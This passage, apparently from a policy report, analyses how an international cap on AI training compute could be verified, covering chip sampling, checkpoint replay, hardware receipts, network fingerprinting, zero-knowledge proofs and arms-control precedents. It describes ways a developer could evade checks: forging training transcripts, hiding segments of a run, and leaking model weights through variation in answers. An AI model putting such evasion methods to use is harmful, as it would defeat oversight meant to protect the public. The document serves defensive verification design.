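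Catching smaller runs takes far more inspections. Shavit calculates that it would take about 24,300 samples a year to catch a GPT-3-sized run (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP) within a month in a fleet of 100,000 chips. For runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier chips, already twice the number he assumed.

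Training on fewer chips for longer does little to help a developer avoid detection, because inspectors visit more times during a longer run. Shavit finds that it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

However, the formula's guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the cap. A snapshot from the first 10^26 FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit suggests halving the threshold to make up for this, but the inspectors would then also pick out Juniper's legal run of 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and would have to establish when it ended.

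The scheme also involves more customers than a cap seems to require. Inspectors can't tell from one slice of weights whether the model is large or small, so any developer whose chip they select must have a transcript ready. A weather simulation has no weights, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish it from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only those that the state lets the verifier monitor. Many chips sold before 2023 also lack the security features that the logging needs.

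### Can a developer fake the transcript?

Shavit took the test for transcripts from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that a model was theirs. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, W, and repeats the recorded training steps between them. It then compares its own result, W′(i+k), with the developer's later checkpoint, W(i+k):

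‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights after *k* steps. The tolerance ε allows for small numerical differences. Checking a few such segments takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

Other researchers soon found ways to construct false transcripts that passed the original test. Shavit's problem is harder because a treaty violator knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing on a forgery than on the run itself, whereas Jia and colleagues wanted to stop a thief who had only the finished model. Shavit left a provably secure test as an open problem. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* still classes checkpoint replay among the methods that give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees.

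He suggests several ways to make forgery harder. The treaty could require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, which would stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret. Developers could also commit to their settings and training data before they start, when they can't yet know what weights a snapshot will capture. Committing to the data in advance doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data.

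Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a protocol for showing which data produced a given set of weights. For a cap, the amount of data matters more than its content, because verifiers can calculate the training FLOP from that amount and the model's size.

### Repeating part of the run in a trusted cluster

Juniper wouldn't hand its checkpoints and data to a foreign inspector. Shavit therefore proposes that both sides use a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world and no lasting storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* draws on his work and that of Baker and colleagues. It likewise describes a verifier re-running parts of declared workloads in a data center that all parties trust not to leak.

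Suppose Juniper saved a checkpoint every six hours, which divides its 90-day run into 360 segments. It has already given the verifier hashes of the checkpoints, code and data. The verifier chooses a segment, say from noon to six o'clock on February 14, and enters the matching hashes into the cluster. Juniper loads the files. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, then trains from the noon checkpoint on the same data and compares the result with the six o'clock checkpoint. It also compares the result with any snapshot a chip logged. In Shavit's procedure, the cluster outputs only "passed" or "failed," and a failure leads to an investigation.

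Re-running segments also tests the size of the run. If each segment takes 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, all 360 come to 0.8 × 10^26. If Juniper actually trained until the end of April, it would have run 480 segments, for a total of 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, and would have to hide 120 of them to declare only 360. If it left them out in one block, the weights would jump at that point in the transcript by more than six hours of training could reproduce. Ten randomly chosen segments would include that jump only 3% of the time. But the jump would probably be large enough to notice, and Shavit notes that developers may have to disclose the distances between checkpoints so that the verifier can decide which segments to examine. If Juniper instead spread the missing work evenly, every segment would contain eight hours of training labeled as six, and re-running any of them should expose it.

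The time needed to check a segment depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Juniper's six-hour segment used 154,200 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 equally fast chips would need more than six days to repeat it. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, repeating a segment would take about four hours. But Juniper would then have to store 12,960 checkpoints, or about 130 petabytes if each took up 10 terabytes. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

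Even if the developer is honest, a re-run may not match the original training exactly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. These differences grow from one training step to the next. Too tight a tolerance would fail honest developers, while too loose a tolerance could let a forged record pass. Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip, but a 1,000-chip cluster would also have to imitate the way Juniper divided the work among 25,700 chips.

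Engineers have since learned to remove much of this noise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites work showing that inference can already be repeated bit for bit if the hardware, low-level software and grouping of requests are the same. It also reports that DeepSeek has released software of this kind for a frontier model, supposedly with little loss of speed. A developer would have to record its software versions, random seeds and how it divided the work among chips. The verifier could then repeat the computation on identical hardware or a simulation of it. This evidence mostly concerns inference, and matching a long stretch of training across thousands of chips is harder.

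Building the cluster may be the largest obstacle. The verifier has to be sure the machines really perform the test, and Juniper has to be sure the machines can't send its model anywhere. A neutral third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could guard it together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the projects governments would have to start early.

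### Receipts signed by the chips

The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose would make a re-run unnecessary because they would record the computation as it happened. Inside the enclosure, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read what goes in and out. Whenever the chip passes on a result, such as an updated slice of weights, the processor attaches a signed receipt showing how much computing went into it. Trying to open the enclosure erases the key used to sign the receipts.

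Other guarantee processors can combine these receipts. Suppose the chips at Juniper's two sites contributed 4.5 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to the finished model:

4.5 × 10^25 + 3.5 × 10^25 = 8.0 × 10^25 < 10^26

The processors can add up the computation recorded in a model's receipts, going back to its random starting weights, and sign a new receipt showing only that training used less than 10^26 FLOP.

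If the processors added up totals every time chips exchanged results, they would count some work more than once. Suppose two chips have each done 5 units of work and swap results. Each result now depends on 10 units. If they swap again and add the totals, they get 20, although neither chip has done more work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes avoiding this with a log that has a separate entry for each contributing chip. A log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, and intermediate processors could shorten it by summarizing groups of chips.

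Data from outside the cluster are also a problem because they could contain the results of earlier computing that the log would miss. The paper proposes recording the hash and amount of any such data as a new entry, so that the verifier could ask where a suspiciously large file came from. Petrie and colleagues still consider computing hidden in supposed training data an open problem, though they think it is probably solvable.

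A receipt for one model doesn't show that the state didn't train others. Ruling that out still requires compute accounting, with receipts for everything the state's chips did. But the verifier no longer has to guess at utilization, because the guarantee processors can also confirm when a chip was idle. They could also enforce the cap by blocking any operation that would take a model above it.

All of this depends on rival states trusting the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider adapting existing security chips, designing new ones jointly, and using two at once. With two chips, each bloc would supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The two blocs' enclosures could also be nested. They suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from,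 say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%, which they think would be tolerable.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and testing them thoroughly. If a manufacturer had produced 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. An illegal run in the fictional state needs about 32,000 chips, so if all of them were compromised, the sample would almost certainly include some. The inspectors would still have to recognize the flaw. Sampling offers much less protection against theft of a model, since a single compromised device may be enough to copy it.

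The researchers mostly agree that such hardware can be built, but they are less sure how secure it would be at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. They therefore think occasional physical inspections and a registry of chip locations would be needed.

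### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A device on the data center's network could collect evidence without any change to the chips, but neither side would trust a device built by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* addresses this with passive optical splitters, which send each party a copy of the light in a fiber. Both parties can check what the device does, and neither can interfere with the other's copy.

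The device overwrites parts of each message that could carry hidden signals and sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals nothing. When it needs a random number, each side commits to one before either side reveals theirs, and the device combines the two. It then hashes the content. As in Cankaya's system, the verifier receives only the hashes and later picks some records for a secure facility to check. Here, the facility checks them by repeating the computation.

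If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 random ones has a 96% chance of finding at least one. But this is of limited use for enforcing a training cap, because the device sees only traffic that crosses the boundary of the data center, which the paper assumes consists of users' questions and a model's answers. The chips in a secret training run would mostly communicate with one another inside the building. The design is instead meant to keep the operator from getting the results out. To detect the training, the verifier would need compute accounting or further taps on the internal network, which the researchers plan to describe separately.

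Getting results out would be harder but still possible. An AI model's answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons, and an operator could hide information in that variation. In the worst case the paper considers, 200,000 chips answering users at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference more exactly repeatable would reduce this leak.

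The paper estimates storage costs for a data center with 100,000 chips. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a year's data would fill 1,260 petabytes. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the researchers estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes to store the hashes. The researchers think better data handling could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude. A small team of engineers might build a demonstration device in a few months.

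So far the device has run only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Commercial equipment already performs several of the device's tasks at such speeds, but nobody appears to have tested the whole device.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let Juniper keep its model on its own machines. Juniper would commit to its data and starting weights, then prove that each training step had turned the old weights into the new ones. The verifier could then calculate the run's FLOP from the number and size of the steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for fine-tuning. The proof hides the training examples and intermediate calculations, but reveals short digests of the models and data, certain budgets,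 and whether the training followed an agreed policy.

The proof is difficult to produce because it has to cover every intermediate value in the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model required about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fitted on a chip with 80 gigabytes only because the software handled one layer at a time. The proofs also use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas AI chips are built for fast, approximate calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last.

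Proofs that cover an update to all of a model's weights have worked only on small networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds per training step for a network with 10.1 million parameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes a faster system, zkDL, which took less than a second per step for a network of similar size. A trillion-parameter model is about 100,000 times as large as these networks.

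The proofs for larger models cover fine-tuning that leaves most of the model unchanged. In the November 2026 review in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the largest model with a proven training step has 13 billion parameters. The system trains only a small add-on to the model, but a proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step it covers. Committing to the model takes another 156 to 554 seconds on one A100 chip.

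In the fictional state, a training run at the cap occupies about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If proving it took a thousand times as much work as the training, the state would need roughly 32 million chips for another 90 days, more than all the frontier AI chips counted worldwide. The real requirement could well be higher, because pretraining changes all the weights and not just a small add-on.

The developer could prove only a few steps that the verifier chose at random after seeing the commitments. If the run had 100,000 steps, each would take 78 seconds to perform and, at the same ratio, nearly 22 hours to prove on all 32,000 chips. Ten proofs would keep the cluster busy for nine days, adding a tenth to the cost of the run. The proofs would be good evidence that falsehoods were not widespread in the transcript, but they would probably miss a single false step.

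The newest result, from Liang and colleagues, avoids the problem by proving a finished model's test score instead of its training. The developer commits to the model, then proves its score on test data that the auditor chooses afterward. The estimated time is 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. These figures are sums of separately measured operations on artificial data, not timings of a complete proof. Because the proof doesn't cover training, the time doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but the proof also can't show whether the run stayed within a cap.

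### Exposure, trust and readiness

If these methods work as intended, they reveal much less than handing over the underlying records and models would. They differ more in what the two sides have to trust than in how much they reveal.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What has to be trustworthy | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and chip inspections | Hashes, where the sampled chips are, and whether the transcripts pass | Firmware, chip registry and trusted cluster | A proposal without a forgery-proof test of transcripts |
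| Re-running in a trusted cluster | Whether chosen segments pass, and perhaps distances between checkpoints | The cluster's results and its isolation | Replay works in principle; a cluster that rival states trust has yet to be built |
| Hardware receipts | That a total is below the cap | Guarantee processors, enclosures and factories | A design that needs new or modified hardware |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Hashes, and whether chosen records pass | The site's physical isolation and the replay facility | A design with a small software simulation |
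| Zero-knowledge proofs | That the proven statement is true, and whatever the statement itself reveals | The cryptography and the agreed statement | Single fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion parameters |

If a trusted cluster leaks, Juniper could lose the model, because the test requires its weights and data to be there. With hardware receipts or zero-knowledge proofs, the weights and data can stay on Juniper's own machines, and a flaw in the method would be more likely to let a false claim pass than to expose the model. A developer might therefore prefer receipts or proofs, even though they are the furthest from being ready.

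Re-running is probably the closest to practical use. It needs no new chips, and guards and inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says more generally that physical access can often replace technical solutions that don't exist yet. A state would have to let a few of its developers' most valuable files into a room it shares with a rival, but it would control how they got there and could watch everything that came out.

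Baker and colleagues group similar mechanisms into layers, each able to complete all the checks, and suggest using several layers for redundancy. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But the layers have to be independent in practice. Two methods that send their evidence to the same trusted cluster would both fail if someone had tampered with that cluster.

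## Combining totals with detail on request

Re-running part of Juniper's training would put its most valuable files at some risk, so a treaty would probably reserve that step for cases where something already looked wrong. Otherwise, the state would report totals and keep the detailed records to itself. New START, the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear safeguards all combine summary figures with closer checks, though they differ in who sees which information.

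### New START's six public numbers

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Because these limits applied to national totals, accurate totals were enough to show compliance. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, complained that the first public release contained just six numbers, far fewer than were released under the earlier START treaty. For September 2020, the United States declared 1,457 warheads and Russia 1,447, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2020).

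The two governments told each other much more than they told the public. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), in "The World and Japan" Database, let either side publish the aggregate numbers, but neither could publish coordinates, site diagrams or the weapons' unique identifiers unless both agreed. Missiles in storage carried such identifiers to reduce concern about hidden stocks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

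Both sides also had to keep this shared database current. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that a side that removed a missile from its launcher for maintenance had to notify the other within five days. Each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow it by satellite.

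The warhead total was the hardest figure to check, and the sides released the detail behind it in stages. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how this worked. Twice a year, each side declared its national total, subtotals for land-based and submarine missiles, and a figure for each base open to inspection. It gave the number of warheads on each missile only during an inspection, and only for the base being inspected. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked its warhead count. They could do this up to ten times a year, out of a total of 18 inspections of all kinds, according to NTI (2021).

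If one side had 300 deployed missiles and 50 carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have an 84% chance of finding at least one of those 50. With only five such missiles, the chance would drop to 16%. The inspections were therefore better at deterring large violations than small ones.

The counting rules also affected how much the inspectors had to see. The earlier START treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried, so inspectors mostly needed to count missiles. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate and more intrusive. A treaty capping training could similarly multiply chip-hours by a fixed utilization of 40%, as in START, or require measured utilization, as in New START.

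If the host said that an object on a missile was not a warhead, inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it wasn't nuclear, without needing to know what it was.

### When the detail stopped

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. It stopped exchanging data but said it would keep to the main limits (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States responded by withholding its own data.

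After that, the United States had only Russia's promise to stay within the limits and what its own satellites and spies could find. The State Department had high confidence that Russia conducted no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads when it last reported, and the department thought it might have exceeded that by a small number for part of the year. The department could not determine whether Russia had complied, and it acknowledged that inspections and fresh data would not have removed all the uncertainty. A verifier who estimates computing from outside a data center would similarly be able to rule out a large excess but be unsure whether a state near its limit had exceeded it.

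The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently didn't respond before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen in November. They pledged further dialogue but announced no concrete agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are believed to have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

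The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that inspectors from any of the three will visit the others' sites soon. One of its analysts co-wrote a proposal to count launchers and bombers by remote sensing instead. Remote sensing might work for missile silos, but not for checking what chips do inside a data center.

### Chemicals that companies make legally

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel in one respect, because most of the chemicals it monitors belong to companies that use them lawfully. Phosgene, for example, was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is also used to make plastics.

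For such chemicals, governments report national totals for production and trade. They also declare individual plants that exceed a threshold, which depends on how dangerous the chemical is. The threshold is between one kilogram and one tonne a year for chemicals on the second of the convention's three lists, and 30 tonnes a year for those on the third, which includes phosgene. A plant that makes a chemical on the third list reports its output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, similar to the size bands that a state could use for training runs.

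These declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors routinely visit some of the declared plants. Other member governments can see the declarations under confidentiality rules, while the public sees only summaries.

The national totals can't show that a country has no chemical weapons, because the convention doesn't cap lawful production and a weapons program would need only a small part of it. They are mainly useful for checking countries' reports against each other. When one country exports a listed chemical to another, both should report the same quantity, but often they don't, and the OPCW has recorded such mismatches year after year. These can arise because a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, or because the two customs services classify a mixture differently. If every mismatch led to an inspection, the inspectors would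 spend most of their time on paperwork errors.

The convention also provides for challenge inspections, which a member can demand anywhere on another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Managed access lets the host protect secrets that inspectors don't need to see. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also have inspectors choose a few buildings at random, and limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. But if the host restricts access, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way.

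No member has used this right in nearly three decades. The record fits two explanations. The threat of an inspection may have been enough to deter violations, or governments may avoid making a public accusation that an inspection might fail to confirm. New START's inspections, by contrast, required no accusation and were routine until the pandemic.

### A nuclear balance sheet

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check their accounts of nuclear material. The calculation resembles compute accounting. For each plant or part of a plant, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is

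MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what arrived or was produced, Y is what left, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end. Suppose a plant begins with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 150 and ships 120. It should have 430, so if the operator measures 427, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

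A single national figure for plutonium would prove little, because a state could take material from one plant and cover the gap with a false entry at another. States therefore report to the IAEA batch by batch. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant operators' records, weigh and sample some batches, and check the seals on others. The IAEA keeps the detailed data confidential, even from most other governments, and publishes general conclusions about each state. This regime comes closest of the three to giving an outside body detailed records while keeping them from rivals.

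Nuclear accountants face the same scaling problem as a verifier with a growing fleet of chips. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1% error, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA compensates with cameras, seals and more frequent material balances.

The balance also covers only declared material. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared material about twice a year and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them at the same nuclear center that the inspectors were visiting. Outsiders learned how far the program had advanced only after the war. States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which broadens what a state must declare and lets inspectors take environmental samples and visit more places, including undeclared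 ones.

In North Korea, the checks did find a mismatch. In 1992 it declared a small amount of separated plutonium, about 90 grams, from one round of processing. The IAEA's samples suggested there had been several rounds. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding the waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. The mismatch had led to a request for inspection, as intended, but nobody could make North Korea open the sites.

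### A tiered scheme for training

War on the Rocks describes an institution that could run such a scheme for AI. In its example, the United States and China agree that neither will train a model using more than a set amount of computing without declaring the run in advance and letting it be monitored. Runs above that amount would still be allowed, so the agreement would provide warning rather than a cap. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, would receive narrowly specified records or reports, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access if the evidence suggested a violation. The two states would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

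A training cap could use the same secretariat. The next table illustrates how it might divide the evidence for the fictional state, using methods from earlier sections.

| Level | What it contains | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine declaration | Totals by use, number of runs in each size band, chips at each site | Secretariat; the training total could be public | Every quarter |
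| Committed records | Customer and run records, with hashes of checkpoints | The company or host government; the secretariat holds only the root hash | Every quarter |
| Opened records | Entries for particular chips and dates, linked by owner | Named secretariat staff | After a trigger that the state can't explain |
| Managed access | Code, data and checkpoints for a few segments of a run | Nobody outside the company; a trusted cluster releases the verdict | If the records don't settle the question |

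The second level resembles the system Perry and Zhukov designed for warheads, in which one side periodically asks the other to open past entries.

At the last level, managed access could work much as it does at a chemical plant. The host might cover other customers' racks and let inspectors read the serial numbers of chips the inspectors had picked at random. Inspectors would not need to see the engineers' screens. It would help if secret government work happened elsewhere. Harack and colleagues include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, among their best practices for verification.

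Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Committed billing records need less new technology than a trusted cluster, so parties could introduce the upper levels of the table before the rest of the scheme is ready.

### What should open the records

A treaty would need a more exact trigger than "evidence suggests noncompliance", which is a reasonable principle but would leave the parties arguing over every request. For example, if the compute accounting left more than an agreed amount unexplained, the secretariat could ask for records from the sites concerned.

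Another is a mismatch between two parties' records. Suppose companies in the fictional state report renting 20 million chip-hours in a neighboring country, while the neighbor reports renting them 14 million. At 40% utilization, the missing 6 million chip-hours come to 0.09 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap. A reseller or a billing period that straddles two quarters could explain the difference. Experience with chemicals suggests that such differences will be common and mostly have innocent causes, so the treaty should probably exempt small ones unless they keep occurring in the same direction.

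Tips could also justify opening records. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as relatively simple, ready to implement and backed by precedent, but add that the programs' effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A tip often names a place and a date, which narrows the search. If an employee says that 33,000 chips trained one model from January to March, the secretariat can ask the state to open the entries for those chips and leave the rest closed. A government with intelligence about a site could also submit a tip without revealing how it learned of the site.

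A rival could also invent a tip. One safeguard would be to add a yearly quota of checks that need no trigger, like New START's inspections. A request would then seem less like an accusation, and the host couldn't tell which requests followed a tip, which would protect the source.

The secretariat should respond to any trigger by first asking for clarification, as in the escalating steps Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings. If it couldn't account for 43 million chip-hours, for example, the operator might provide maintenance logs for a cooling failure that slowed two sites. If the logs didn't cover the whole gap, the secretariat would inspect the records for those sites and then perhaps re-run a few segments.

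### How a loose trigger makes access routine

The size of the remainder that triggers access matters a great deal because honest operators will far outnumber cheats. Suppose a treaty covers 200 fleets of 100,000 chips each, for a total of 20 million, about the number of frontier chips in the world. The secretariat reviews each fleet every quarter, for 800 reviews a year, and two of those reviews involve a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. The number of violations and the error rate below are invented.

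The secretariat estimates each fleet's utilization with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 4.3 percentage points, or 0.33 × 10^26 FLOP. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest fleet will sometimes appear to have done that much unexplained work, or twice as much. The probability that a triggered request concerns a real violation is

P = d × v ÷ [d × v + f × (1 − v)]

Here v is the share of reviews that involve a violation (1 in 400), d is the chance that a violation sets off the trigger, and f is the chance that an honest fleet sets it off.

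| Remainder that triggers access (× 10^26 FLOP) | Chance of catching a violation | Requests to honest fleets per year | Share of requests that concern a real violation | Chance that an honest fleet gets a request within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 98% | 127 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 0.67 | 84% | 18 | 8.5% | 9% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 1 | 48% | 0.5% |

With the loosest trigger, the secretariat catches nearly every violation but demands records from honest fleets 127 times a year. Half of honest operators would receive at least one request within a year, and 87% within three years. Access that the treaty described as exceptional would become routine, and states that had agreed to declare totals would in practice be handing over records. With the strictest trigger, the secretariat almost never requests records from honest operators, but it misses half the violations.

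The secretariat can do better by asking for an explanation before it demands records. Suppose it uses the loosest trigger, and explanations clear 90% of the honest fleets it flags but only 10% of the cheats. It would then demand records from about 13 honest fleets a year and still catch 88% of violations. Both figures are better than those in the middle row of the table. The other honest operators it flags would only have to write an explanation, which is a nuisance but reveals much less than opening their records.

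The calculation assumes that errors are independent from one quarter to the next. But an honest operator whose chips run less efficiently than the secretariat expects would set off the trigger repeatedly. The operator would need either a corrected estimate or a lasting agreement about its efficiency.

False alarms also cause political problems. War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. A government that had answered 18 groundless requests would have little patience for such demands, and critics abroad could cite the requests as proof that something was wrong.

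### Delay, refusal and fishing

Tiered access is slow. If an illegal run ends in March, the state reports its totals in April, and the secretariat spends May asking for explanations, then inspectors won't see the records until June. Reporting totals more often would help only a little, because the state could reach the cap in 29 days by using all its chips together.

Advance notice is a better remedy. If developers must declare large runs before starting them, as in the War on the Rocks proposal, an undeclared run is a violation as soon as it crosses the reporting threshold. A tip or a power reading could expose it while it was still running. Delay during an inspection is a smaller problem if the operator has already published hashes of its records. Under the chemical convention, a host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. An operator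 could load different software in much less time, but it couldn't change the hashes it had already published.

Refusal is more serious, as North Korea and Russia have shown. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that the other parties could presume it hides a substantive one. That presumption is stronger if the original trigger was strict, because a secretariat that asks too often learns less from a refusal. If cheats refuse 90% of requests and honest states refuse 10%, perhaps to protect military work, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 1.5% to 12% with the loosest trigger, from 8.5% to 46% with the middle one, and to 89% with the strictest. With the loosest trigger, most refusals would therefore come from honest states.

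States will also suspect that a rival is using requests to learn their secrets. A yearly quota would limit this, as it did for New START's inspections, and would force the verifier to save its requests for the strongest cases. With the middle trigger, about 20 requests a year would be enough for all 200 fleets. The secretariat could also require approval from more than one party before it opened records. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar rule for any action taken with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. Each extra approval adds delay, however, and gives a state with allies on the governing body a chance to block the request. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

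These safeguards reduce the incentive to fish for information but can't remove it. An inspector who has seen one run record from Juniper will still know what it contained, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies to exceptional access as much as to routine reports.

### Why chips are harder than missiles

Chips can be counted as missiles can, so a chip registry could use much of New START's approach, including unique identifiers and notice of every move. But a training cap limits what the chips do, and after a run finishes, inspectors have only records and saved files to examine. Computing time is more like nuclear material, which flows through a plant, but a plant operator can weigh the material left at the end of the year. Unused computing time leaves nothing to measure, so the verifier has to decide whether to believe that the chips were idle.

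Arms control has mostly avoided limits of this kind. Perry and Zhukov point out that nuclear treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers because these are relatively easy to observe. Short-range nuclear warheads remained largely outside formal verification, and the American government thinks Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of them. Like those warheads, a training run is harder to observe than a missile in a silo.

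Mistakes are also harder to correct than under a limit on warheads, where a side with ten too many can take them off their missiles and let the other side inspect. A state can promise to delete an illegal model, but other states would struggle to confirm that it had, because a copy fits on a few disks.

The two sides may also be less willing to tolerate a small risk of cheating. The State Department couldn't confirm Russia's warhead count in 2024, but it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security interests. Both countries had thousands of warheads, so a few more probably made little difference. War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear treaties rested partly on this kind of parity, and that an AI race may offer no comparable basis for restraint if the winner might keep a lasting monopoly. If one hidden training run could produce that monopoly, the secretariat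 would face pressure to use the loosest trigger in the table.
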